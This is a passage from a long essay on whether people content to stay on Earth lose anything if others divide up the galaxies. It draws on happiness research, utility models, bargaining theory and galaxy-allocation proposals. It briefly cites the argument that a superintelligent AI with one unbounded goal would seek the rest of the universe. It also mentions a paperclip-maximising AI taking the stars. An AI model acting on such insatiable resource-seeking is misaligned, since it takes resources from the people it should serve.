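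Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. He sent prompts to the phones of 33,391 employed Americans, typically three times a day for several weeks, asking them to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

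A logarithmic rise means that happiness keeps increasing with money, but each additional dollar adds less. Going from $500,000 to $1 million goes with the same gain in happiness as going from $50,000 to $100,000, although it takes ten times as much money.

Kahneman and Killingsworth later reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. They suggest that a high income may not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as heartbreak, bereavement and depression. Among people of middling happiness, happiness kept rising at a steady rate. Among the happiest 30 per cent, it rose faster above $100,000, although the evidence for this was weaker. They conclude that the 2010 study overstated the plateau because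 its yes-or-no questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

These differences are all small. Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or roughly four points for each tenfold rise in income. If the trend continued, a hundredfold rise would add about eight points and a 10²⁰-fold rise about 80. But the median person was already above the middle of the scale, so could gain fewer than 50 points. Either the trend must flatten before incomes rise that far, or people must come to feel better than anything they now call "very good". Data on present-day incomes cannot show which would happen.

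It is also unclear how much of the difference money causes. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, point out that the joint analysis compared people with different incomes without adjusting for other ways they might differ. Good health, for instance, might raise both income and happiness. Some American and German studies, cited in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* (2022), found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

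Several other studies support a continued rise. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) compared rich and poor both between and within countries, and concluded that "If there is a satiation point, we are yet to reach it." *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) used algorithms that do not fix the curve's shape in advance, and still found a logarithmic curve. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth added 2,129 millionaires and 49 people from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. Life satisfaction averaged just above 4 out of 7 among people on low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. The rise seems to extend well beyond ordinary salaries, but 49 people are a very small sample, and the comparison does not show that wealth made them satisfied.

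People's well-being may depend more on their income rank than on what their money buys. In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) analysed Gallup data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80 per cent of the countries, well-being was more closely associated with a person's rank in the national income order than with income itself. If well-being depends on rank rather than income, making everyone ten times richer would leave average happiness about the same. The happiness of the very rich would then be poor evidence that everyone needs more matter and energy, though competition for rank could still create endless demand for them. The link between rank and well-being was about 80 per cent weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement, so how much people care about rank may depend on the society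 they live in.

### Wanting to go and wanting it to happen

Wanting to live on another planet is different from wanting humanity to settle other planets. Someone might refuse a place on any ship but be sorry if nobody ever left. Someone else might love to see Saturn up close but think it wrong to fill other galaxies with people or machines. Views about population are also separate, since a person could want many more people to exist without minding how far from Earth they lived.

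A poll in which nearly everyone declined to travel would therefore show only that few people would miss the journey.

The surveys of ideal lives give only weak evidence about what people want to happen far away. Hornsey and colleagues asked nine questions about the ideal society, on topics such as morality, freedom, crime and technological progress, but none about how many people should exist or how far they should spread. In the first survey the average answer was about 72 out of 100, so people chose less than the maximum for society, as they did for themselves.

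The lottery allowed people to count helping others as part of their ideal life. Reynolds notes that those who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would spend it on social problems, although most of them would still have used it for themselves. When asked about their values, they cared no more about other people's welfare than the other participants did. Anyone who mainly wanted as many people as possible to live well should have chosen $100 billion, because it can buy far more medicine and food than $10 million can. Most participants didn't choose it, which is weak evidence that few people want this above all else. The evidence is weak because a question about a person's own ideal life draws attention to their own comfort.

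### How a minority could account for most demand

Suppose that 75 people out of 100 want $10 million each and the other 25, roughly the overall share who chose the top prize, want $100 billion each. The 75 want $750 million in total, while the 25 want $2.5 trillion, or 99.97 per cent of the combined amount. If only 8 people wanted $100 billion, as in the Chinese sample, they would still account for about 99.9 per cent. These shares might have been higher if the lottery had offered a larger prize.

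Most people can therefore have limited wants even though almost all the demand for resources comes from people whose wants seem unlimited. Satisfying the 75 people with limited wants would take only 0.03 per cent of what the whole group wants. If their answers are a good guide, they would lose little by being excluded from everything beyond that. The other 25 could lose a great deal.

It might also matter very little to some of those 25. Because every lottery had the same odds, a person would choose $100 billion even if she thought it only slightly better than $1 billion. A survey could separate mild preferences from strong ones by making the top prize harder to win. Someone with a mild preference would switch to a smaller prize as soon as the odds worsened. Someone who valued money linearly would still choose $100 billion over $10 million at a thousandth of the odds, because the prize is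 ten thousand times larger.

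## Wants that more resources keep serving

A person who would choose $10 million over $100 billion for herself may still have a want that no finite amount of money could fully satisfy. She might want a limited amount of comfort for herself and as many happy lives as possible elsewhere. The second want may be too weak for her to notice or for a survey to detect. Being excluded from distant resources could then be a great loss to her, even if she is content at home.

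### One linear preference is enough

A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but almost nobody keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. By contrast, many people would keep improving the world for as long as they saw cheap and pleasant ways to do it. Someone who wants both oxygen and a better world will always have a use for more resources, because a satiable preference and an insatiable one are insatiable when added together. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this example to support the claim that a superintelligent AI with many goals would want the rest of the universe even if only one of those goals had no limit.

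The addition works the same way for people, but the size of the gain matters more in their case. An AI that met no resistance might take a galaxy for a trivial gain, so the strength of its preference would hardly matter. How much a person loses by being excluded depends on how much she would have gained.

The same page describes two other ways an AI could stay unsatisfied. It might never be certain that it had achieved its goal, or it might want to defend something until the end of time. The woman with the garden could also keep buying guards and sensors to improve her chance of keeping it. But if that chance is already 99.9999 per cent, all the galaxies in the universe could add at most one chance in a million. She would always prefer more resources but would lose almost nothing by going without them, whereas under a linear preference the value of additional resources has no upper limit.

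Suppose her utility is

u = −1/x + ey

Here x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on happy lives elsewhere, both in multiples of what an average person consumes today. The first term is the utility function with an exponent of 2, which levels off quickly. The second term is linear, with a weight e of 10⁻¹² (one trillionth).

At today's level of consumption, which counts as one unit, she values a little more spending on herself a trillion times as much as the same amount spent on others. The value of extra spending on herself falls with the square of her consumption, so at a million units it is one trillionth of what it is today. She therefore spends her first million units on herself and the rest on other lives. If she has 10²⁰ units, the spending on other lives adds about 100 million to her utility, while raising her own consumption above today's level can never add more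 than 1. So nearly all of the cosmic share's value to her comes from her want to support other lives, which is too weak to affect anything she does today.

This want could outweigh what she wants for herself even within the solar system. If one unit is 2.3 kW, today's average energy use per person, a nine-billionth of the Sun's output is about 18 trillion units. She would value the other lives about 18 times as much as everything she could gain for herself.

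The result does depend on the weight. The last column of the table covers the earlier bet, in which someone with a hundred times present consumption either wins 10²⁰ times the present level or falls back to it. With an exponent of 2 and no linear preference, she needs a better than 99 per cent chance of winning to accept it.

| Weight of the linear preference | Most she spends on herself | Value of the linear good bought with 10²⁰ units (all possible private gain = 1) | Chance of winning at which she takes the bet |
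|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 units | 100 trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 million units | 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 billion units | 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 1 trillion units | 0.0001 | about 99 in 100 |

The bet is one way to check whether someone has such a preference. A person who would refuse it at odds of one in a million either has no linear preference or gives it a weight below about 10⁻¹⁴. Many people would probably refuse, though they might hesitate more before refusing if they thought of the prize as happy lives for other people, since losing would only return them to the way people live now.

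A formula of this kind may also not fit real people. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill say that probably no numerical function could represent most people's views about which outcomes are better. A person also might not add her wants together. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* treats a person's moral views as possible parties to a deal. The view that favours as much welfare as possible could have agreed to give up its influence in a universe as small as ours in return for more influence in a much larger one. Someone who acted as if she had made that deal would let her satiable wants decide what happens here. The essay accepts that a utilitarian might reject this reasoning.

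### Spending and giving as people grow richer

The worked example is a precise version of an argument in Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). They expect advanced AI to make the people who decide society's direction millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most people have both selfish and altruistic preferences, and the selfish ones usually have faster diminishing returns. As people grow richer, an extra dollar therefore does more for their altruistic preferences than for their selfish ones. Someone with even a weak preference for promoting the good would end up devoting almost all their resources to it.

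Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this argument. They think that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever preferences level off most slowly. They doubt those preferences will be altruistic, and cite billionaires' giving as evidence. Billionaires held about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They gave away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Richer people do not seem to give away a noticeably larger share of their money, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one.

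The $50 billion is a rough estimate. According to a footnote in *Better Futures*, people with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires own around a quarter of that group's wealth. Another footnote says that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of their spending. Their wealth has grown since then. *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion* (Bernama, 2026) reports that the latest Forbes list has 3,428 billionaires with a total of $20.1 trillion. If their giving had stayed at $50 billion a year, it would now be about 5 per cent of their income, assuming a 5 per cent return on their wealth.

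These figures are weak evidence about very faint preferences. The average billionaire on the new list has about $5.9 billion, which at 5 per cent brings in $293 million a year, roughly 27,000 times average output per person in 2017. Someone with the utility function in the example would give nothing away until she had a million times the average, so she would look completely selfish on a billionaire's income.

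The figures are evidence against stronger preferences. With a weight of one in a million, the average billionaire would keep about $11 million a year and give away the other 96 per cent. Few billionaires do this, although some may be saving to give more later. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that new technology will offer more ways to spend money on oneself, so people may not become more generous even when they are far richer than anyone is now.

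### Caring about what happens far away

Concern for other people is the linear preference that someone on Earth could most easily have. A man who leaves money to a hospital that will open after his death can want its patients to recover. In the same way, the woman in her garden can want people in another galaxy to live well, even if no news of them could ever reach her.

It is less clear that she is worse off if the wish goes unmet. If only experiences make a life go well or badly, she loses nothing, because her days in the garden are the same either way, but if it is good for people to get what they want, she may lose a lot. On either view, she seems to be a counterexample to the third premise of the argument for indifference, that what people cannot use is worth nothing to them. She would give up some of her own comfort to make those distant lives go better, so those lives are worth something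 to her.

But she may not need to own the galaxy. If its owners fill it with lives she thinks are good, she gets much of what she wanted and loses only the difference between their use of the galaxy and the use she would have chosen. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses at the size of this difference. He expects that if people bargain successfully, a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would produce a future perhaps ten times worse, as he would judge it, than his own values would, and probably not a thousand times worse. He presents this as good news, but an altruist who accepted the factor of ten would still lose nine-tenths of the value of every galaxy that went to others.

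Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect larger losses. Two people might both become utilitarians who want to maximize pleasure, but still disagree about what pleasure is and which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently. With enough technology, each would design a galaxy so closely around their own answer that the other would consider it nearly worthless. Someone with a less specific wish, such as for people everywhere to live in whatever way suits them, would have much less to lose.

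Ideological and religious wants can be linear too. A believer who never leaves Earth could want as many worshippers of her god as the universe can hold. She might get little of what she wants from galaxies that other people control. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but follow different deities, and no single act of worship gives both of them what they want.

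Many religious attachments are different because they concern particular places. *Stratified Utopia* gives Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges as examples, and argues that an equivalent site elsewhere could not replace them. Satisfying this kind of attachment requires preserving Earth, and acquiring distant galaxies would not help.

Linear wants may also be more common in some groups than in others. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom imagines a future for people much like himself, whom Hanson describes as leftist academics in rich Western societies. Other people, now and in the past, have wanted honour, victory over their enemies or an enormous number of descendants. Those descendants could use up any number of galaxies, even if the person who wanted them stayed at home.

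### Collections and copies

Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe linear selfish preferences. Some people might want more galaxies for their own sake, like collector's items, or more and more shrines to themselves that benefit nobody else. They would not need to travel to satisfy either preference.

Collectors today often want a particular set of things, though, and can complete it. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a multi-millionaire wants every known Roman coin that bears a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could stop once he had them all. A galaxy collector could also stop eventually, but about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and looking at each for one second would take 634 years without sleep. She could look at many of them through a telescope without owning any, so a claim to them would matter only if she cared about ownership itself. Some people might, but nobody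 has yet had a real chance to find out.

Others might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. In a comment below *Stratified Utopia*, the essay's author imagines everyone staying on Earth while also having millions of copies in space, made by cloning and uploading. People might agree to keep the copies on Earth as traditional humans, since this would restrict only about a billionth of each person's copies.

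The original in the garden would not feel her copies' bliss. If she wanted the copies to exist for their own sake, her preference would be a narrow kind of concern for others. If she wanted them for herself, she would have to believe that a copy's life was in some sense hers, which is a disputed view of personal identity. Christiano thinks people rarely want to spend a large part of civilisation's resources on themselves. He acknowledges that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may be unusual in this respect.

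### Status

John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) divides human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours own, and Keynes thought they might soon meet these well enough to prefer spending their energy on other things. People feel relative needs only if meeting those needs makes them feel superior to others. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

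Keynes predicted in an essay that living standards in progressive countries would rise between fourfold and eightfold within a century, and he imagined a fifteen-hour working week. In *Revisiting Keynes*, a book about the essay, economists credit him with foreseeing the rise but think he was wrong to expect a short working week and consumers who had enough. Relative needs may be part of the explanation. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1977 that as people grow richer, positional goods make up a larger share of what they want. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for humans?* suggests that this could continue if AI makes everyone rich, with people spending ever more time and money on things like tickets to the most popular events.

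A want for status differs from a linear preference because doubling everyone's holdings changes nobody's rank. People can compare themselves by ordinary possessions such as gardens if nobody on Earth owns a galaxy. But if half a village owns galaxies, the other half may feel poor in houses that would have delighted them before. This depends on whom they compare themselves with, since someone may care far more about her sister's house than about a stranger's galaxy.

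*Stratified Utopia* gives a reason to think that people who compete over wealth would not need many stars. They compare the total price of what they own, not its mass, so the owner of a diamond mine outranks the owner of a gravel pit. Land near Earth would be scarce and expensive, while distant galaxies would be cheap, so a rich person might show off with a house by the sea rather than a galaxy.

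This reply is only partly convincing, because a low price per galaxy can still add up to a large fortune. If each galaxy sold for a billionth of the value of all the land on Earth, the 20 billion galaxies within reach would be worth twenty times as much as the land, and someone who owned a tenth of them would be richer than all the landowners on Earth together. Distant holdings would therefore affect rank unless they were worth little in total or people on Earth left them out of the comparison.

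Rivals could also agree to stop. *Stratified Utopia* describes competition for rank as a negative-sum game, since both sides use up resources and neither moves ahead for long. In The Economist's article, Bostrom similarly calls some of this competition a failure of coordination. People could keep the kinds of rivalry that need almost no resources. Becoming the best chess player in the world, for example, takes little more than a board, and interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue first beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

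### Whether a longer life needs more galaxies

A longer life looks like a selfish want that could scale with resources. The energy available for useful work is finite, so a person with a thousand galaxies might be able to live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. This could be roughly true for a mind that runs on a computer, because its years of experience would depend on how much energy it had and how fast it used that energy.

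A biological body needs very little energy by comparison. Someone who used 100 kW for a billion years would consume as much as the Sun gives off in about eight millionths of a second. A second galaxy's energy could extend her life only if she outlived Harry's replacement for the Sun, which would last 9.1 quadrillion years.

Accidents would almost certainly kill her first. Suppose medicine prevents ageing and disease, and she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying by accident each year. She would live for another 10,000 years on average, and her chance of surviving for a million years would be less than 1 in 10⁴³. Halving the yearly risk would double her expected lifespan. Safer vehicles or better surgeons might achieve that, and neither would require resources from distant stars.

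She could remove this limit by moving her mind into a computer and storing backups. She would then no longer be biological, and so not an Earth-bound person as meant here. Still, someone who thinks she might make that choice in ten thousand years has a reason now to want a share of distant resources.

Most people probably also don't value additional years linearly. Fewer than a third of the participants in Hornsey and colleagues' first survey wanted to live forever, even with eternal youth. *The Lifespan Dilemma* shows how strange a linear preference for years would be. It starts with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying within an hour and an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10 billion) years. She then receives a series of offers, each making the possible life vastly longer but very slightly less likely. If she values years linearly, she should accept every offer, and after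 enough of them she will almost certainly be dead within the hour. Most people would want to stop somewhere, which suggests that extra years eventually add little for them.

### Whether reflection would change what people want

*Stratified Utopia* uses an introspective test in which a person imagines that the universe is ten times larger than expected. The test also works with a smaller universe. If the universe turned out to be a tenth of its expected size, a person who cared only about weekend parties would have no reason to grieve.

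The essay's doubt about this test is based on construal level theory, the idea that people think about distant things abstractly and near things in concrete detail. Concrete opportunities prompt the wish for parties or admiration, so someone who felt nothing about the size of the universe might still mind a great deal if a neighbour received ten galaxies and she received one.

Abstract thinking may instead exaggerate altruistic wants. Christiano observes that people seem more inclined to make judgements that others would praise when they consider the far future. So introspection about galaxies could make people look more generous than they would prove to be. Better evidence would come from a decision with a real cost, such as whether to give up a tenth of one's income so that one more galaxy would eventually contain happy people.

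People might also change their minds after thinking longer. *The Lifespan Dilemma* describes scope insensitivity, the tendency to react similarly to very different quantities, as the brain's failure to multiply. If that is why people feel no more strongly about a billion distant lives than about a million, careful reflection might correct it.

*Stratified Utopia* suggests several ways conversations with a superintelligent AI could have this effect. A person who learned to see the world in terms of fundamental physics might stop thinking of "here" and "now" as special. She might also grow fond of AI systems and come to care about minds that could live anywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find it plausible that reflection with such help would make linear preferences much more common.

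But people may not want to follow their reflections that far. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. After countless years of ethical thought, you might conclude that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, and that you should spend the money on someone else. Most people would buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would think such reflection senseless, expect it not to change their views, or find the person they would become undesirably alien. *Stratified Utopia* similarly predicts that someone who wants to protect her family would resist any process that might weaken that wish.

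Reflection could also make preferences more limited. A person who noticed that her love of long life committed her to almost certain death within the hour might decide that she had never valued each extra year equally. Arguments about large numbers can make people doubt the principle of multiplying value by quantity, as well as persuade them to follow it.

If linear preferences become common, most of them may not be altruistic. As a rough guess, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that for every person with altruistic preferences there will be about ten with roughly linear preferences. Exclusion would probably be hardest on people who want things for themselves or their own cause. An altruist can be glad that strangers are happy in a galaxy she doesn't own, but someone who wants to fill a galaxy with shrines to herself gets nothing if its owner uses it for something else.

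## What a claim to galaxies is worth to someone with no use for them

A galaxy can be valuable to someone who has no use for it, because she could presumably sell it to people who want to fill galaxies with happy lives or with shrines to themselves. If other people divide the galaxies among themselves and give her neither a share nor a payment, she may consume as much as before and still be poorer than she could have been.

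Someone with no use for galaxies could still sell a claim to them, so how much she loses by giving it up depends on what the payment would have bought. If she can't afford a doctor, a modest sum could change her life. But if she already consumes a hundred times as much as people do today and her utility levels off quickly, no payment could add much to her comfort. A resource can therefore be worth something to a person who can't use it, though she gains little by selling it if she already has nearly everything she wants.

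Instead of money, she could ask for a guarantee that nobody will block her sunlight, dismantle Jupiter or settle next door without her permission. To someone with few unmet wants, keeping what she has may be worth more than any sum. Buyers with linear preferences could give her that guarantee and lose little, because the solar system is a minute part of what they want.

### Earth for some, galaxies for others

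*Stratified Utopia* proposes an exchange of this kind for the whole cosmos. Space would consist of concentric shells around Earth. In the innermost shell, people would still drive to school and go to parties at weekends, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out there would be people who live for centuries, then people with redesigned bodies, then simulated worlds. The outermost shells would hold whatever arrangement of matter best served the most abstract values, even if nothing there resembled a person.

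"Firewalls" would keep news of the outer shells from reaching the inner ones, where it might make ordinary life seem trivial. A claim holder behind a firewall could not find out what a distant galaxy was worth, so she would have to agree on the terms of any sale before the firewall went up.

A footnote to the essay gives an example in which ordinary values give resources near Earth a hundred times as much weight as distant ones. Scale-sensitive values, on which more is always better, have the opposite weights. If each side starts with half of both kinds of resource, each scores 50.5. If they trade until the ordinary side has everything near Earth and the scale-sensitive side has everything else, each scores 100.

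Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar exchange in their essay for Forethought. Most people in their example want a "common-sense utopia", while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Each group then gets a future that it considers nearly as good as possible.

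Moorhouse and MacAskill list other reasons to trade. Someone who wants a benefit within her lifetime could sell to someone willing to wait a billion years. If aliens may already have settled a galaxy, an owner who dislikes risk could sell it to a buyer who minds the risk less. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help by drawing up contracts that neither side can break and by finding deals that people would otherwise miss. But they think trade would do much less for two groups with linear preferences, since each would want the same galaxies for a different purpose. The gains are largest when one side wants a lot and the other wants little, as Earth-bound people with satiable wants do.

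### Why the estimate is only 5 per cent

*Stratified Utopia* reaches its estimate of about 5 per cent by multiplying the probabilities of four premises:

| Premise | What it requires | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% |
| Value composition | Ordinary and scale-sensitive values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
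| Resource compatibility | The two kinds of value still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

The essayist calls the multiplication naive and gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent in a later comment. Multiplying is correct only if each probability already assumes that the earlier premises hold. If the four figures are separate guesses, the true answer could well be higher, because the premises support one another. For example, two sides that want different things have less reason to break their agreement.

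The first premise gets the highest probability because the author thinks several routes lead to the same division. In a market, people would sell what they value less. In a war, each side would concentrate its forces on what it values most. A negotiation, an AI that acted on humanity's considered values, or a dictator with both kinds of value could also produce this division. War seems the weakest of these examples. One commenter expects it to end with the winner taking everything, and a victorious utilitarian army would have no obvious reason to stop at the edge of the solar system.

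The second premise fails if one set of values dominates. An AI that wanted to turn all matter into paperclips might take the stars. But if it had to buy them, it would be another bidder, and Earth-bound people's claims would be worth more.

Some conflicts have nothing to do with how much each side gets. The same commenter imagines one person who sees the natural world as full of suffering and another who would find life in a fully managed environment a kind of torture. The author replies that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, and so would care far more about distant resources than about Earth. But the author accepts that contested sacred sites are a real problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple in Jerusalem, others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it, and no number of galaxies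 would compensate either group.

### A bargain in numbers

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting how two sides will divide something. It selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is its utility with a deal minus its utility without one.

Let x be the Earth-bound side's share of all the resources within reach. Suppose its utility is

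x / (x + k), with k = 10⁻⁹

This utility starts at 0 and approaches 1, and it reaches one half when x equals k. On Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies, that means 20 galaxies, which is extremely generous for people who need about one star. The other side has a linear preference, so its utility is whatever share remains, 1 − x. If they fail to agree, both sides get nothing. Nash's rule then maximises

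x(1 − x) / (x + k)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2kx − k = 0, and the positive solution is

x = √(k² + k) − k ≈ √k ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

The Earth-bound side gets about 0.003 per cent of the total, or 630,000 galaxies, and the linear side gets the rest. Each side is 99.997 per cent satisfied. A different rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, and leads to almost exactly the same split.

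The Earth-bound side ends up with far more than the 20 galaxies that would half satisfy it, because the rule compares percentage changes in utility. When that side has 20 galaxies, a few more raise its utility by several per cent and barely lower the other side's. The percentage gain and loss become equal only when the Earth-bound side has around 630,000 galaxies.

Suppose the Earth-bound side wants less, so that one star is enough to half satisfy it, and that 10²² stars are within reach, in the middle of Ord's range. Then k is 10⁻²² and the Earth-bound share is about 10⁻¹¹, or 100 billion stars. That is roughly one Milky Way, the same share that the majority takes in Moorhouse and MacAskill.

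The result also holds if humanity gets far fewer galaxies. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which expanding alien civilisations leave humanity with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity got only 100,000, and the Earth-bound side still needed 20 to be half satisfied, that side would get about 1,400, and each side would still be nearly 99 per cent satisfied.

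### When the other side can take everything

These results depend on what happens if the talks fail. The example assumed that the linear side would then get nothing, so it had a strong reason to agree. If it could instead take everything without a deal, its utility without an agreement would be 1. Giving the Earth-bound side any share would then make it worse off, so the Earth-bound side would get nothing.

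Between these extremes, the linear side could take most of the cosmos by itself but would lose a fraction s of it in the process. It might lose that much in a war or through delay, for example. If the Earth-bound side would still get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives it a share of √(k² + ks) − k. With k at 10⁻⁹ again, the results are:

| What the linear side would lose without a deal | Earth-bound side's share | Earth-bound side's satisfaction |
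|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.997% |
| 1 per cent | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.97% |
| One millionth | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% |
| One billionth | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 29% |
| One trillionth | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.05% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |

Earth-bound people who want little can do well even from a very weak bargaining position. If their refusal to cooperate would deprive the other side of even a millionth of the cosmos, they can get almost everything they want. But wanting little doesn't protect them if their refusal would deprive the other side of almost nothing. A purely selfish side that values resources linearly would then take even the small share they want, because that share is still worth something to it.

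Nash's rule is also only a model of how people bargain. A much stronger side might make one offer and refuse to discuss it, or threaten to make the world worse unless it got its way. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if only a few people hold power, some values may have nobody to bargain for them.

### Why the date matters

People with the same preferences could also reach very different bargains depending on when they negotiate. Take a woman who gets 99 per cent of her possible utility from comfort, which levels off as in the example, and 1 per cent from a linear want, such as happy lives elsewhere. If she bargains while she has nothing, comfort matters far more to her than the linear want. Under Nash's rule she gets about 0.003 per cent of the total, as before, which leaves her 99 per cent satisfied and the other side with nearly all the galaxies.

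Now suppose that she is already rich and will stay comfortable with or without a deal. The bargain can only give her more of the linear good. Her gain is proportional to her share, x, and the other side's gain is 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half, so she now gets half the cosmos. Her satisfaction rises only from 99 to 99.5 per cent, while the other side's falls from almost 100 per cent to 50.

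Her linear want is as weak as before, but this doesn't reduce her share under Nash's rule, which doesn't depend on how strong one person's wants are compared with another's. She would still get half even if the want made up only a trillionth of her utility. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the general point, without these numbers, that people bargaining now might be content with goods that soon stop adding much, but once they were very rich, only their linear wants would be left, and these would be much harder to satisfy.

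Those who want the galaxies therefore have a reason to seek an early agreement, while everyone else has a reason to wait. But if the side that wants the galaxies grows strong enough in the meantime to take everything without loss, a woman who waited gets nothing, when she could have had 0.003 per cent. She would do best to secure that small share early and keep a veto over the rest, if anyone would agree to that.

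### Tickets to the galaxies

People could each receive a claim to part of the cosmos and decide for themselves whether to sell it, instead of bargaining as two blocs. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasters at AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a scheme of this kind. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, superintelligence arrives in 2040, and people then divide up space with its help.

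Plan A covers the division of space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance rather than in its main text. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team worried policymakers in Washington would find it strange to read about what type of auction decides who gets how many galaxies.

Each person would receive tickets worth, on average, one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. If each galaxy had its own draw, roughly one person in seven would win none, so even people who wanted a galaxy might prefer to trade before the draw. Anyone could sell their tickets for assets on Earth. The supplement raises the possibility of a waiting period before sales, but describes even this as somewhat paternalistic.

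Owners could use their galaxies largely as they liked, within rules against slavery and torture. The supplement suggests putting a guardian AI on every probe to stop settlers from seizing other people's stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* develops this idea further. *On Owning Galaxies* is more sceptical, attributing the belief that property rights will survive superintelligence to a lack of imagination. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers describes the epilogue as a concrete sketch and thinks that in practice people should mostly hand such questions over to AI systems by then.

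For a woman who wants only her garden, tickets have an advantage over a bargain between blocs because nobody has to guess what she wants. She can sell the tickets if they are useless to her, or keep them if she secretly cares about distant lives.

### Selling too cheaply

In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers or shares cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of what the state had given away. Ownership of galaxies could become concentrated in the same way. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, some people buy up other people's galaxies, and wealth from before superintelligence permanently shapes who owns space.

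The comparison is weaker in one respect, since many Russians sold because they were poor and needed cash. In the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*, everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, so nobody would have to sell a claim to galaxies to buy food.

Ignorance, as well as poverty, can lead people to sell too cheaply. Russians had little idea what a share in a state oil company would be worth, and there are no past sales of galaxies to judge by. A woman who considers her claim useless might accept the first offer and learn a year later that her neighbour got a thousand times as much. A waiting period would help, since people could watch early auctions, if there were any, and consult AI advisers before deciding. But a ten-year wait would help less if her wants changed after a century.

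### A flooded market

UmamiCuboid, a commenter on the scenario, doubts that most people would sell. Giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would create so much new capital that there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Even people who care only mildly about their galaxies might keep them rather than sell for so little.

A rough calculation supports the first part of this objection. The world's billionaires hold about $20.1 trillion. If they spent all of it on the 20 billion galaxies within reach, they would pay an average of about $1,000 per galaxy, or $2,000 for one person's share of two galaxies. Few people would consider that full compensation for losing a part in the future of the universe, though someone with a very low income might welcome it.

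The price would rise as buyers grew richer. A footnote in *AI 2040* puts the growth of the world economy in the 2030s at about 200-fold. If billionaires' fortunes grew at the same rate and they again spent everything, one person's two galaxies would fetch about $400,000, or three months of the 2035 dividend. Losing the chance to sell would matter very little to a comfortable person in a world this rich, but it would matter much more to her if the economy grew just as fast and nobody paid her a dividend.

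UmamiCuboid's objection and the Russian example lead to different predictions. If people sell cheaply, a few buyers end up with most of the galaxies. If they refuse, ownership stays widely spread and there is less reason to worry about concentration. The outcome depends on how many people place no value on a distant galaxy, because they would sell at any price, even in a flooded market. The lottery study, in which most people turned down the chance of a larger fortune, suggests that there could be many of them. But people often refuse to sell things they have never used, and they might treat a galaxy the same way.

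### Inequality that never ends

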